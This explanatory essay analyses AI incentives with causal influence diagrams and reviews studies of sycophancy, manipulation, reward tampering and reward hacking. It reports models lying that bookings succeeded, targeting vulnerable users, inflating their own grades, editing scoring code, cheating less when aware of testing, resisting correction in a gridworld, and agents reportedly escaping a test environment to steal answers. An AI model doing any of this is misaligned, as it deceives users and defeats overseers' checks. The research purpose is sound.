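To find the value of control, a researcher compares the best expected score a model can get with the best it could get if it also chose how some variable behaves. Under the definition that Everitt and colleagues give, a variable X has positive value of control if

max<sub>π</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[U] < max<sub>π, g</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[U<sub>g</sub>],

where E<sub>π</sub>[U] is the expected score under policy π, and g is a rule that replaces X's structural function. The new rule may use only the inputs that the old one had.

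In the plan example, where a user rates a model's verdict on a plan, the best expected rating was 0.788. Suppose the model could also choose the user's opinion. No arrows lead into that opinion, so the model would have to choose it without regard to whether the plan is sound. The best policy would still be to agree:

all users like their plans: 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.78

all users dislike their plans: 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.82.

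The model would do best if everyone disliked their plans, because most plans are unsound and agreeing would then usually also be correct. The value of control over users' opinions of their plans is 0.82 − 0.788 = 0.032. The model would gain more from control over the plans themselves. If every plan were sound, agreeing would earn 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.86. Users would presumably welcome that, so a positive value of control is not in itself a sign of danger.

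A researcher checks a graph for value of control by removing the links from useless observations, which gives the minimal reduction, and then looking for a directed path from the variable to the utility node. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a man deciding whether to water his lawn, who would like to control the weather because it affects the grass. He has no reason to control whether his newspaper arrives, because the newspaper could affect the grass only through his decision to water, and he doesn't need it to make that decision.

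Neither the calculation nor the graphical test shows whether the model has any means of changing the variable. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected to an earlier definition of incentives for this reason. Under that definition, a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way to do so. Similarly, in the plan example, the user formed an opinion before the model answered, so no path leads from the answer to the opinion, and the model cannot obtain the 0.82.

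### What a model can change through its answer

An instrumental control incentive requires both that the model can affect the variable and that the variable affects the score. In the version that Carey and colleagues give, there is such an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*, there is some situation the model could face, pa<sub>D</sub>, and some alternative decision d, for which

E<sub>π*</sub>[U<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub> | pa<sub>D</sub>] ≠ E<sub>π*</sub>[U | pa<sub>D</sub>].

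Here X<sub>d</sub> is the value X would have taken if the decision had been d. The left-hand side is the expected score when X takes that value but the model still makes its actual decision. This is a nested counterfactual, since it places the result of one hypothetical inside another. Carey and colleagues illustrate it with a lecturer who can put a lecture online, which affects attendance and therefore test results. The nested counterfactual is how students would do in the test if the lecture stayed offline but attendance fell to what it would have been with the lecture online.

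Everitt and colleagues explain the same idea by imagining two copies of the decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the score, there is an instrumental control incentive on X.

A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to the utility node through X. In the plan example, no such path passes through the user's opinion, so the model has no instrumental control incentive on that opinion, even though its best policy is always to agree. A model can therefore have a strong incentive to flatter people without having any incentive to change their minds.

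The user's belief after reading an answer is another matter. It needs its own node in the diagram, because the answer can affect it.

### An overconfident answer

Suppose a model can give either a plain answer or an overconfident one. The numbers are again invented. A plain answer convinces the user with probability 0.5 and an overconfident one with probability 0.9. The score is 0.8 if the user is convinced, plus 0.1 for a plain answer, so the expected scores are

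plain: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.50

overconfident: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

The optimal policy is overconfidence, with an expected score of 0.72. The test for an instrumental control incentive on the user's belief keeps the overconfident answer but gives the user the belief that a plain answer would have produced. The expected score then falls to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, so the incentive is present. Compared with answering plainly, the model gains 0.32 through the user's belief and loses the 0.10 bonus for plainness, for a net gain of 0.22.

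A model can have an incentive to affect a user's beliefs without having an incentive to mislead. Suppose the answer is right 60% of the time, the model can't tell when, and the score is now 0.8 for convincing the user of a right answer and −0.8 for convincing the user of a wrong one. Convincing a user then adds 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16 on average. The plain answer scores 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.1 = 0.18 and the overconfident one scores 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.144, so the model should answer plainly. It still has an instrumental control incentive on the user's belief, because a plain answer that convinced as many people as an overconfident one would score 0.244. A good teacher is in the same position, since teaching works by changing what students believe.

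The first scoring rule rewards the adviser for convincing the user, whether or not the answer is right. Under the second, the score also depends on the truth, which the diagram shows as an extra arrow from the truth to the score. So someone checking an adviser should look for a path to the score through the user's beliefs, then check whether the score also depends on those beliefs being true.

### Recommendations and predicted clicks

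Everitt and colleagues apply the idea to a system that recommends posts and earns its score from clicks. The system chooses posts using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect the user's later opinions, and those opinions affect what the user clicks on. The path

posts → influenced opinions → clicks

gives the graph an instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinions. The system might do well by making users' tastes more predictable. There may be value of control on the original opinions too, but the posts come too late to change them.

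The proposed fix scores the system on predicted clicks instead of actual ones. A separate model predicts these clicks from the posts and the user's original opinions. The posts still influence the user, but no path runs from the influenced opinions to the score. The system can still learn that a keen gardener will click on posts about roses, but it gains nothing by turning other people into gardeners.

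Whether the repair works depends on what the prediction model has learned. Suppose developers train it on real clicks, some of which users made only because the posts had changed their opinions. Its predictions will then include clicks gained through influence, and the recommender will pursue them even though the graph has no path through influenced opinions. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar gap in systems where one component, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, scores them. The actor's score comes from the critic rather than the world, so the test for a single decision finds no incentive to control the world. But because the critic has learned to predict real rewards, the actor still behaves as if it had that incentive.

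Conversations raise a related difficulty because the model makes a new decision at every turn. Researchers can treat the whole policy as one decision, but then they can't say which answer an incentive belongs to. They can also study one answer and hold the rest fixed, but this misses how a model that adapts would change its later answers.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turned the repair into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They use the term "delicate state" for parts of the world that deliberate action can easily harm and for which it is hard to specify a good reward. A user's political beliefs are an example. A developer could in principle reward a model for giving users the right beliefs, but would then have to write down which beliefs are right. They propose that the developer instead remove any reward for changing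 users' political beliefs.

A path-specific objective gives the model credit only for effects that do not pass through the delicate variable. Calculating it takes three steps:

1. Choose a default action, such as a plain answer.
2. Work out what value the delicate variable would have after the default action.
3. Score each possible action as if the delicate variable had that value, whatever the action would really have done to it.

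The score for action a is U<sub>π, Z<sub>ā</sub>, a</sub>, where ā is the default action, Z<sub>ā</sub> is the value the delicate variable would take after ā, and π is the policy the model will follow in later steps.

In the overconfidence example, with the plain answer as the default, the overconfident answer scores 0.40 and the plain one 0.50, so training now favours the plain answer. With the overconfident answer as the default, the scores would be 0.72 and 0.82. The gap is 0.10 in both cases because the answer can now affect only the style bonus. The choice of default matters when the reward for an action depends on the user's state, as it does for recommendations.

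Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways of estimating what the delicate variable would have been:

| Baseline | What the method assumes about the delicate variable | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | It develops as it would under a trusted default policy | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State | It follows a rule for how it tends to change | Knowledge of its usual course |
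| Fixed | It stays as it is now | A record of its current value |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled. The predicted-clicks repair uses the fixed baseline. Whichever baseline the developer chooses, the estimate must not depend on the model's own action, or the incentive returns. Experiments alone generally cannot identify these path-specific effects over more than one step, because nobody can observe what a user clicks on after seeing one set of posts while holding the opinions that another set would have produced. The developer needs a simulation or further assumptions.

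In a small test, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets a reward of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective, which treats the person's position as delicate, takes the long route and gets a reward of 1. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short route.

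Farquhar and colleagues regard this flexibility as usually desirable, because the agent adapts to events without causing them. It is less reassuring in an adviser, because a model trained this way would have no incentive to make its users gullible but could still gain from users who already were. Path-specific objectives also don't remove the incentive to flatter, because the user already held the flattered opinion before the model answered.

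### Effects that nobody rewarded

A system with no incentive to change something may still change it. Armstrong and Gorman (2021) raised this objection to the recommender repair in *Counterfactual Control Incentives*, and one of the concept's developers agreed in reply that a system may still influence a variable as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues describe how this could happen. The posts that most interest a user, given the user's current views, might also be ones that would radicalise them. A system that maximises predicted clicks would then show those posts and radicalise the user, even though it gains nothing from that effect.

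An impact incentive covers both influence that helps the model to score and influence that is only a by-product of scoring. A by-product needs a path from the decision to the variable, but not one from the variable to the score. A test for impact incentives therefore flags every variable that the test for instrumental control flags, and others. In the repaired recommender, it would still flag the user's later opinions.

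Path-specific objectives are safe only if side effects on the delicate variable are unlikely to be bad, which Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but survives careless handling. Political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already encounter influences from many directions. Nobody has a good way to prove that a variable is stable, although one example of harmless-looking behaviour that leads to bad results can prove that it is unstable.

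Their own simulation, which had ten types of user and ten types of article, did not meet the condition. Users became more interested in whatever topics they saw, and those who clicked visited more often. The researchers treated interests as delicate and loyalty as something the system could legitimately build. Over 100 runs of 2,000 steps each, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But the drift continued, because even random recommendations caused some, and accurate ones caused more by repeatedly showing people the same topics.

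This result follows from the simulation designers' assumption that exposure increases interest. It is still a counterexample to the idea that a system won't change people unless it has an incentive to. How far this applies to advice depends on whether people adopt the views they often hear from a model, which a diagram of the model's training can't show.

### Which preferences should count

A baseline is a claim about what a user would have been like without the model, and users would change even without it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what a model should aim for when people's preferences change and the model can influence those changes. In their framework, a person's state of mind at each moment determines how they would rate any outcome, so their rating of the same outcome can change over time.

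Carroll and colleagues count an objective as creating an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the model had done nothing. This includes side effects. To show how this differs from an instrumental control incentive, they imagine a model rewarded only for acting at random. That objective doesn't concern the user, so it creates no instrumental control incentive on the user's preferences. But if the random actions happen to change those preferences, they would still say that the objective leads to influence.

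In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them and rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later exposure at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time, its best policy is to expose him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the opposite problem. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant could encourage him to become one, but he would hate the life once he did.

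Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose ratings count. The table gives the best policy under each, assuming that Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories:

| Whose ratings count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Exposes him | Leaves him alone |
| The person's at the end | Exposes him | Encourages him |
| The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
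| Those the person would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| The person's at each moment, with influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| The person's at each moment, planning one step at a time | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Those of one state of mind that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| All of them, with none worse off than if the system did nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

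The third and fourth rows correspond to the fixed baseline and the policy baseline of a path-specific objective. Both protect Bob but not Derek, because Derek started with the ambition that makes his unhappiness look worthwhile and would have kept it. Carroll and colleagues consider encouraging Derek undesirable, though they accept that others may disagree. Scoring by a person's starting preferences can also trap the person in those preferences. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when developers measured his preferences, the highest-scoring policy would keep him that way, even if he later began to have doubts.

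The two objectives that leave both men alone do so because they make the AI do nothing. The last one, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, allows only influence that every version of the person would accept. In many settings no such influence exists, so the only acceptable policy is inaction. A therapist or teacher who followed this rule would often have to stay silent.

Planning over a shorter period is not a general solution either. It removes the incentive to convert Bob, because converting him takes time to benefit the system. But a system that plans only one step ahead will show users clickbait, because they don't lose trust in its recommendations until later. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly for this reason.

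A further example seems to me to do the most damage to hopes for a purely formal solution.

Diana has an AI personal trainer that can nudge her to exercise when she is tired. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but she is glad of it when she is energised. Her case is mathematically identical to Bob's once the names and labels are removed. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the numbers can produce both results. Someone has to judge which changes in a person are legitimate, much as someone has to judge which of an adviser's interests is primary.

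*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and that the last objective in the table leads to triviality unless developers add a way to evaluate changes in preferences. That seems right for advice. People ask for advice partly to change their minds, so a check that flagged every influence on what they believe or want would flag every useful adviser.

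### Training on users' approval

Experiments can show whether models learn the behaviour that, according to a diagram, training rewards. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early test, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations, then trained the model towards the replies with the best ratings and away from those with the worst.

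They used 128,000 opening situations of four kinds. Two of these mainly reward a model for responding to what the user already wants or thinks:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use or violence. The model learned to encourage them.
- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

The other two give the model something to gain by changing what the user believes or does:

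- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed and the user could not see this. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea.
- In conversations about whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

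Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Similar behaviour emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning those users would reward harmful replies. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while treating everyone else appropriately. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. A user who tried such an adviser and found it sensible would learn little about how it treats more vulnerable people.

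Paid graders are safer than users in one respect. A model often has a good deal of information about its users but usually has none about the grader who will score a particular answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on graders in general.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither was reliable. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, it stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter had blocked one way of influencing the rating, but the diagram still had a path from the answer through the user's belief to the rating.

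When Williams and colleagues let the trained model reason in writing before it replied, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. This resembles Goldman's hired witness, who comes to believe the testimony they are paid to give. But as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so it is weak evidence of anything like sincerity.

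The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated, and some were unrealistic. The researchers acknowledge this about the setting in which users enjoy the harmful activity. They argue, however, that a small minority of real users who reward bad advice would be enough to produce the harmful behavior, and the 2% result supports this. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm over shorter ones. The study therefore provides little evidence about slow influence of the kind in Bob's example.

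### Training for sales, votes and engagement

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different personalities, who chose between pairs of messages. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning messages. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict what the audience thought of each message. El and Zou told the models to stay truthful and used GPT-4o to check the messages against the original material.

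The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. The last two columns give the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged.

| Task and model | Gain | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3 | 2.6 |
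| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8 | 5.5 |

El and Zou also checked for populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts. Of the ten combinations of two models and five kinds of problem, nine got worse. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which decreased under both training methods even though its posts became more popular. Approval and accuracy can therefore improve together, as we would expect from the diagram, because a path through the audience's beliefs doesn't determine whether true or false messages win more approval.

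El and Zou's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3-point gain raised Llama's misrepresentation by 5.7%, and the method with the 14.0% rise had a gain of 5.9 points. The abstract's election figures combine results from different models. Most of the percentages are also relative increases on low rates. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, for example, was an increase from 2.28% of sales pitches to 2.60%. The largest change, Qwen's 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, was also substantial in absolute terms, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%.

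The buyers who scored the pitches saw only the messages, so, like Goldman's novice, they could not tell an invented detail from a real one. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Such a detail can win a sale only by changing what the buyer believes about the product. Training on the buyers' choices therefore rewarded claims they could not check.

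El and Zou also asked people to compare sales pitches that Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so the gain in persuasiveness was not confined to simulated buyers. The test did not measure whether the pitches people preferred were the misleading ones. But only 2.60% of the trained model's pitches contained misrepresentation, so most of its advantage must have come from something other than misrepresentation.

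## When does a model gain by tampering with its own reward?

A consultant whose bonus depends on clients' reviews can earn more by giving better advice. She can also earn more without improving her advice, by changing how it is measured. For example, she can choose which clients receive the review form, coach them on what to write, or show them only the projects that went well.

A trained model tampers with its reward when it raises the measured reward by changing the process that produces it, instead of doing the task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to work out when an agent gains by tampering and how developers could remove the gain. In the paper, the process that produces the reward includes a reward function (a program that turns information about the world into a number) and the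 sensors or records that supply the information. It often also includes a way for people to correct the function.

### Three routes to the reward

An agent can tamper with the reward function itself, with the human feedback that shapes it, or with the observations it reads. Each possibility adds a path to the diagram from the agent's action to its reward:

| What the agent changes | Hypothetical example | Path |
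|---|---|---|
| The reward function | A game-playing agent uses a bug in the game to rewrite its own score | action → later reward function → reward |
| Human feedback | An agent avoids the person who would correct its reward function | action → feedback → later reward function → reward |
| Observations | A self-driving car uses a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived | action → link between world and observations → observation → reward |

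All three paths meet the graphical test for an instrumental control incentive, because the action can change the reward through an intermediate variable.

Everitt and colleagues group tampering with the reward function together with tampering with the feedback that trains it, because both change the function. But locking the function's program does not stop a model from misleading the people whose ratings train the function. An answer that misleads one of them can raise the scores of many later answers.

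Some influence on the reward process is legitimate. For example, an agent may change its reward function by asking its user what to do, and it changes the function's input when it turns its camera. Everitt and colleagues count an influence on the function as tampering only if it breaks the conditions under which the designers expected the function to match the task, such as the agent not altering the function's program. For observations, they ask whether the agent has changed their link to the world beyond the intended range. The diagram's arrows do not show these conditions, so someone has to specify them separately.

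### Exploiting a score without changing it

A model can also earn an undeserved score without tampering with the scoring process. In Anthropic's example, an AI playing a boat-racing game circled the checkpoints for points instead of finishing the race. Google DeepMind (2020) calls exploiting a loophole in how designers specified a task "specification gaming". The sycophantic model in the plan example was also gaming its score without tampering, because the score really did measure the user's approval.

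In the diagram, gaming uses the same path as honest work, from the action through the state of the world to the reward. Developers can't delete an arrow on that path without also removing the reward for doing the task, so they need a better reward function, which the remedies for tampering don't supply. Faking the observations is a borderline case, which Everitt and colleagues class as a special kind of gaming. The reward function works as written, but its input is false. Unlike the boat's circling, faking the observations has a separate path to the reward, which developers can try to remove.

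Gaming can be just as serious as tampering. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Stealing answers leaves the marking unchanged, so this was not tampering in the strict sense. Experimenters often call both "reward hacking", which makes their figures harder to interpret.

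### Judging plans by the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues illustrate their remedies with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user in the grid corrects the function if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on tiles that reverse the value of rocks or of diamonds. If one rock and one diamond are within reach, the reward at each step is:

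| Objects in the goal area | Initial function | Corrected function | Function after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 2 |

An ordinary agent maximises the rewards it will actually receive, whatever function produces them. Its best policy is to make both objects worth 1 and then collect both.

One remedy is for the agent to judge every plan by the reward function it has when it makes the plan. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. At step k, the agent maximises

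Σ R(S<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>k</sub>) instead of Σ R(S<sub>t</sub>; Θ<sub>t</sub>),

where S<sub>t</sub> is the state of the world at a later step t, Θ<sub>k</sub> is the current reward function and Θ<sub>t</sub> is the function in force at step t. This deletes the arrow from later reward functions to the reward. The initial function gives 0 for collecting both objects and 1 for collecting the rock alone, so the agent gains nothing by giving itself a more generous function.

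It may still gain by keeping the function it has. If the user corrects the function, the agent will later collect the diamond, which the current function values at −1. An agent that foresees this steers around the user and goes on collecting rocks. Its incentive comes from the path

action → later reward function → later action → state of the world → reward.

Developers can remove this path by making the agent plan as if it would always follow its current reward function. A correction then does not change any plan's score, so the agent has no reason to resist it. In the grid, this agent passes the user, receives the correction and collects the diamond. However, it does not prepare for corrections, even those it could predict, or protect its reward function from accidents.

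The kind of agent developers get may depend on the training algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which estimates the value of the best future actions, may naturally ignore changes to the agent's later behaviour. Some versions of SARSA, a related algorithm that learns from the actions the agent goes on to take, may take those changes into account.

Both designs assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or agents can read the function, the agent might gain by changing it to convince them that it will cooperate. Both also assume that the function rewards only states of the world, not its own contents. The design whose agent foresees its own changes also assumes that the reward function carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might alter the function to learn something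 from the user's reaction.

### Learning from feedback without profiting from changing it

An agent that ignores future corrections cannot plan for them. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider agents that learn what people want but gain nothing by changing what they are taught.

In direct learning, the reward comes from the function the designers intended, which the agent never sees and cannot alter. Feedback is only evidence about that function, so the diagram has no arrow from feedback to reward, and feedback can affect the reward only by informing the agent's later actions. The agent can still gain by making the feedback more informative. This is usually welcome, because it gives the agent a reason to consult its user, but it could also lead the agent to interrogate the user by force.

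Direct learning depends heavily on the designers' assumptions about how feedback relates to what people want. The agent never observes the intended rewards, so it can't check these assumptions against them. Designers might assume, for example, that users pursue the task more or less rationally, but that assumption doesn't hold for feedback the agent has tampered with. The assumptions also determine whether the agent accepts correction, because it will ignore any correction it judges uninformative. This is useful when the user has made a mistake but dangerous when the agent has misunderstood the user.

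Another design rewards the agent using the reward function people would have produced if the agent had followed a safe default policy. This resembles the policy baseline in a path-specific objective, with the reward function as the protected variable. Real feedback no longer determines the reward, though the agent can use it as evidence of what the feedback would have been under the default policy. Designers do not have to specify how feedback reflects people's wishes, but the agent has to learn how people would have updated the function in circumstances that never arose. The agent may also ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the default policy. This could easily include a correction to something unexpected the agent has done.

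Both designs can require a lot of computation. To keep them open to correction, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent plan as if the learning process will never change. The agent then has no reason to stop people from replacing that process if it causes trouble.

Advisers face a related problem when their predictions affect the outcomes that people later use to check those predictions. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives the example of a system that predicts that a company's shares will be worthless. If investors trust the system enough, the prediction may bankrupt the company and so earn the system full reward. A proposed remedy, the counterfactual oracle, scores the prediction by what would have happened if nobody had read it, so the system gains nothing by making its predictions come true.

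Some other safeguards make feedback more accurate without removing the incentive to corrupt it. Developers can give graders a second AI model that points out errors, or tools for examining the first model's internal workings. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Ward, Everitt and colleagues note that both safeguards leave in place the path from the model's behaviour through the human to the feedback. The model also gains an incentive to deceive the helper or disguise its internal workings. These safeguards may still make deception much harder, but the arrows in the diagram do not show this.

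### Rewarding beliefs about the true state

In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. A reward function that counts the diamonds in view then rewards the agent for diamonds that do not exist. If the agent uses the same camera to find its way, covering the lens makes navigation harder. The agent avoids this problem when the reward function has a separate camera.

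Everitt and colleagues describe a remedy by the AI researcher Bill Hibbard that makes the reward depend on what the agent believes about the world. This removes the arrow from observations to reward. An agent that has taped a picture to its lens can remember that it did, so its beliefs about the diamonds need not change.

The remedy requires a reward function that correctly decodes the agent's beliefs. Suppose one version of the agent's predictive model represents 90% confidence that a task is complete as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first encoding would reward the opposite behaviour under the second. An agent that foresees this may resist retraining of its predictive model, just as the rock-collecting agent resisted correction of its reward function. Designers can solve this the same way, by making the agent plan as if the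 model will not change. The agent's observations must also reveal, at least sometimes, whether it has completed the task, because otherwise it has no evidence on which to base its beliefs about completion.

A reward function could instead depend on the agent's whole history of observations and actions, and give reward only if the agent has taken the right steps. Such a function exists in principle whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, but a designer who could specify the right steps would have little need for an agent to find them.

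Developers may find it simpler to encrypt the scoring process or put it where the agent cannot reach it. Everitt and colleagues expect sufficiently capable agents to find ways around most such defences, so they try to remove what the agent would gain by tampering as well as its opportunity to tamper.

### What models do when they can reach their own scores

Diagrams are easiest to test when an experiment changes a single arrow. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news stories. In one condition, each model graded its own answers and the grade was its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but the reward came from an external measure of accuracy. The diagrams for these two conditions differ only in the arrow from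 the grade to the reward, which is absent in the second.

On summaries, the models' grades exceeded their accuracy by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the grade set the reward, and by about 0.55 when it did not. The diagram predicted the direction of this effect, but the models overrated their summaries even when they had nothing to gain. Some of the larger gap came from less accurate summaries. Llama's accuracy was about 0.05 when its grade set the reward, compared with about 0.20 when it trained on the external measure without grading itself. Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20. A model can also inflate its grades while doing a task fairly well, as Mistral did in arithmetic, where it kept an accuracy of 0.75.

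In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) let two small models edit the program that scored them. The models had to improve results on three machine learning tasks, and their instructions did not mention tampering. They tried to change the scoring program in about half of their attempts at the tasks. When Atinafu and Cohen calculated the score with a separate, untouched copy of the program, no tampering succeeded, though the median running time rose by about 25–31%. The tampering rate is probably a poor guide to other models, because it counts any edit to the scoring file and because both models ran under the same two agent designs, which may have affected the rate more than the models did.

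Atinafu and Cohen also wrote scripts to attack the system. Locking the scoring program stopped the scripts from tampering with it but not from reading the test answers, while hiding the answers did the reverse. A diagram with separate paths for the two attacks would predict this result. But a diagram can only predict attacks along the paths it includes. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a case in which the grader ran in isolation, yet the agent's submitted work switched off a check that the grader relied on. Someone who assumed that isolation had removed every path to the grader would have left this one out of the diagram.

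More capable models have also interfered with their scoring. In a 2024 study by Anthropic, models trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks sometimes rewrote their own reward function, although nobody had trained them to. Retraining the models not to game their tasks did not eliminate the behaviour. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats the study as weak evidence, because the rate was below 1% and the training was artificial.

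The cases in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) arose without such special training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of programming and research tasks, using methods such as altering the scoring code and finding stored answers. On another set, where o3 could see the whole scoring function, cheating was more than 43 times as common. Seeing the function may have made cheating easier and suggested the idea, though the tasks differed in other ways. On one task, instructions not to cheat made almost no difference.

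A diagram of METR's tests would not have predicted this, because o3 received no reward for its scores. According to METR, o3 learned to cheat during training, where cheating earned rewards, and carried the habit into similar tests. The relevant diagram is therefore one of the training. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* calls a trained model's utility "a kind of fiction" that is useful if the model still acts as if it were pursuing the old reward.

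Rates also vary widely between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with several kinds of shortcut, including tampering with the functions that evaluated the work. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and differed sharply with the style of training. The safety company Gray Swan found a wider range in December 2026. Its test, as described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A diagram of the scenarios would be the same for both models, so it could not have predicted the difference. Gray Swan counts other shortcuts along with tampering, so the figures do not show how often models changed the scoring itself.

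A low rate may partly reflect a model's awareness that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to one test telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick, tentative experiment on a single environment, but it is a reason not to assume that models behave as well in ordinary use as in tests.

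Models may also copy cheating from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents, in which 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. Most of this cheating was probably closer to exploiting a flawed test than to tampering. A diagram in which rejected work earns nothing would give no reason to expect agents to cheat after a rejection.

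The diagrams are more useful for choosing a response to cheating. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. In the diagram, the penalty adds a path from the action through the monitor to the reward, but leaves the original path in place. METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring function and then repairing them, which removes the path that let cheating increase the reward.

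### Where the comparison with human advisers fails

METR also paid people to attempt its tasks, with higher pay for better scores. It knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, but they rarely used those either. The comparison is informal, but it suggests that an opportunity to raise one's own score predicts cheating less well in people than in some models. People who want a bonus may also care about their reputation or about being honest, whereas the agent in a causal influence diagram has no goal except its score.

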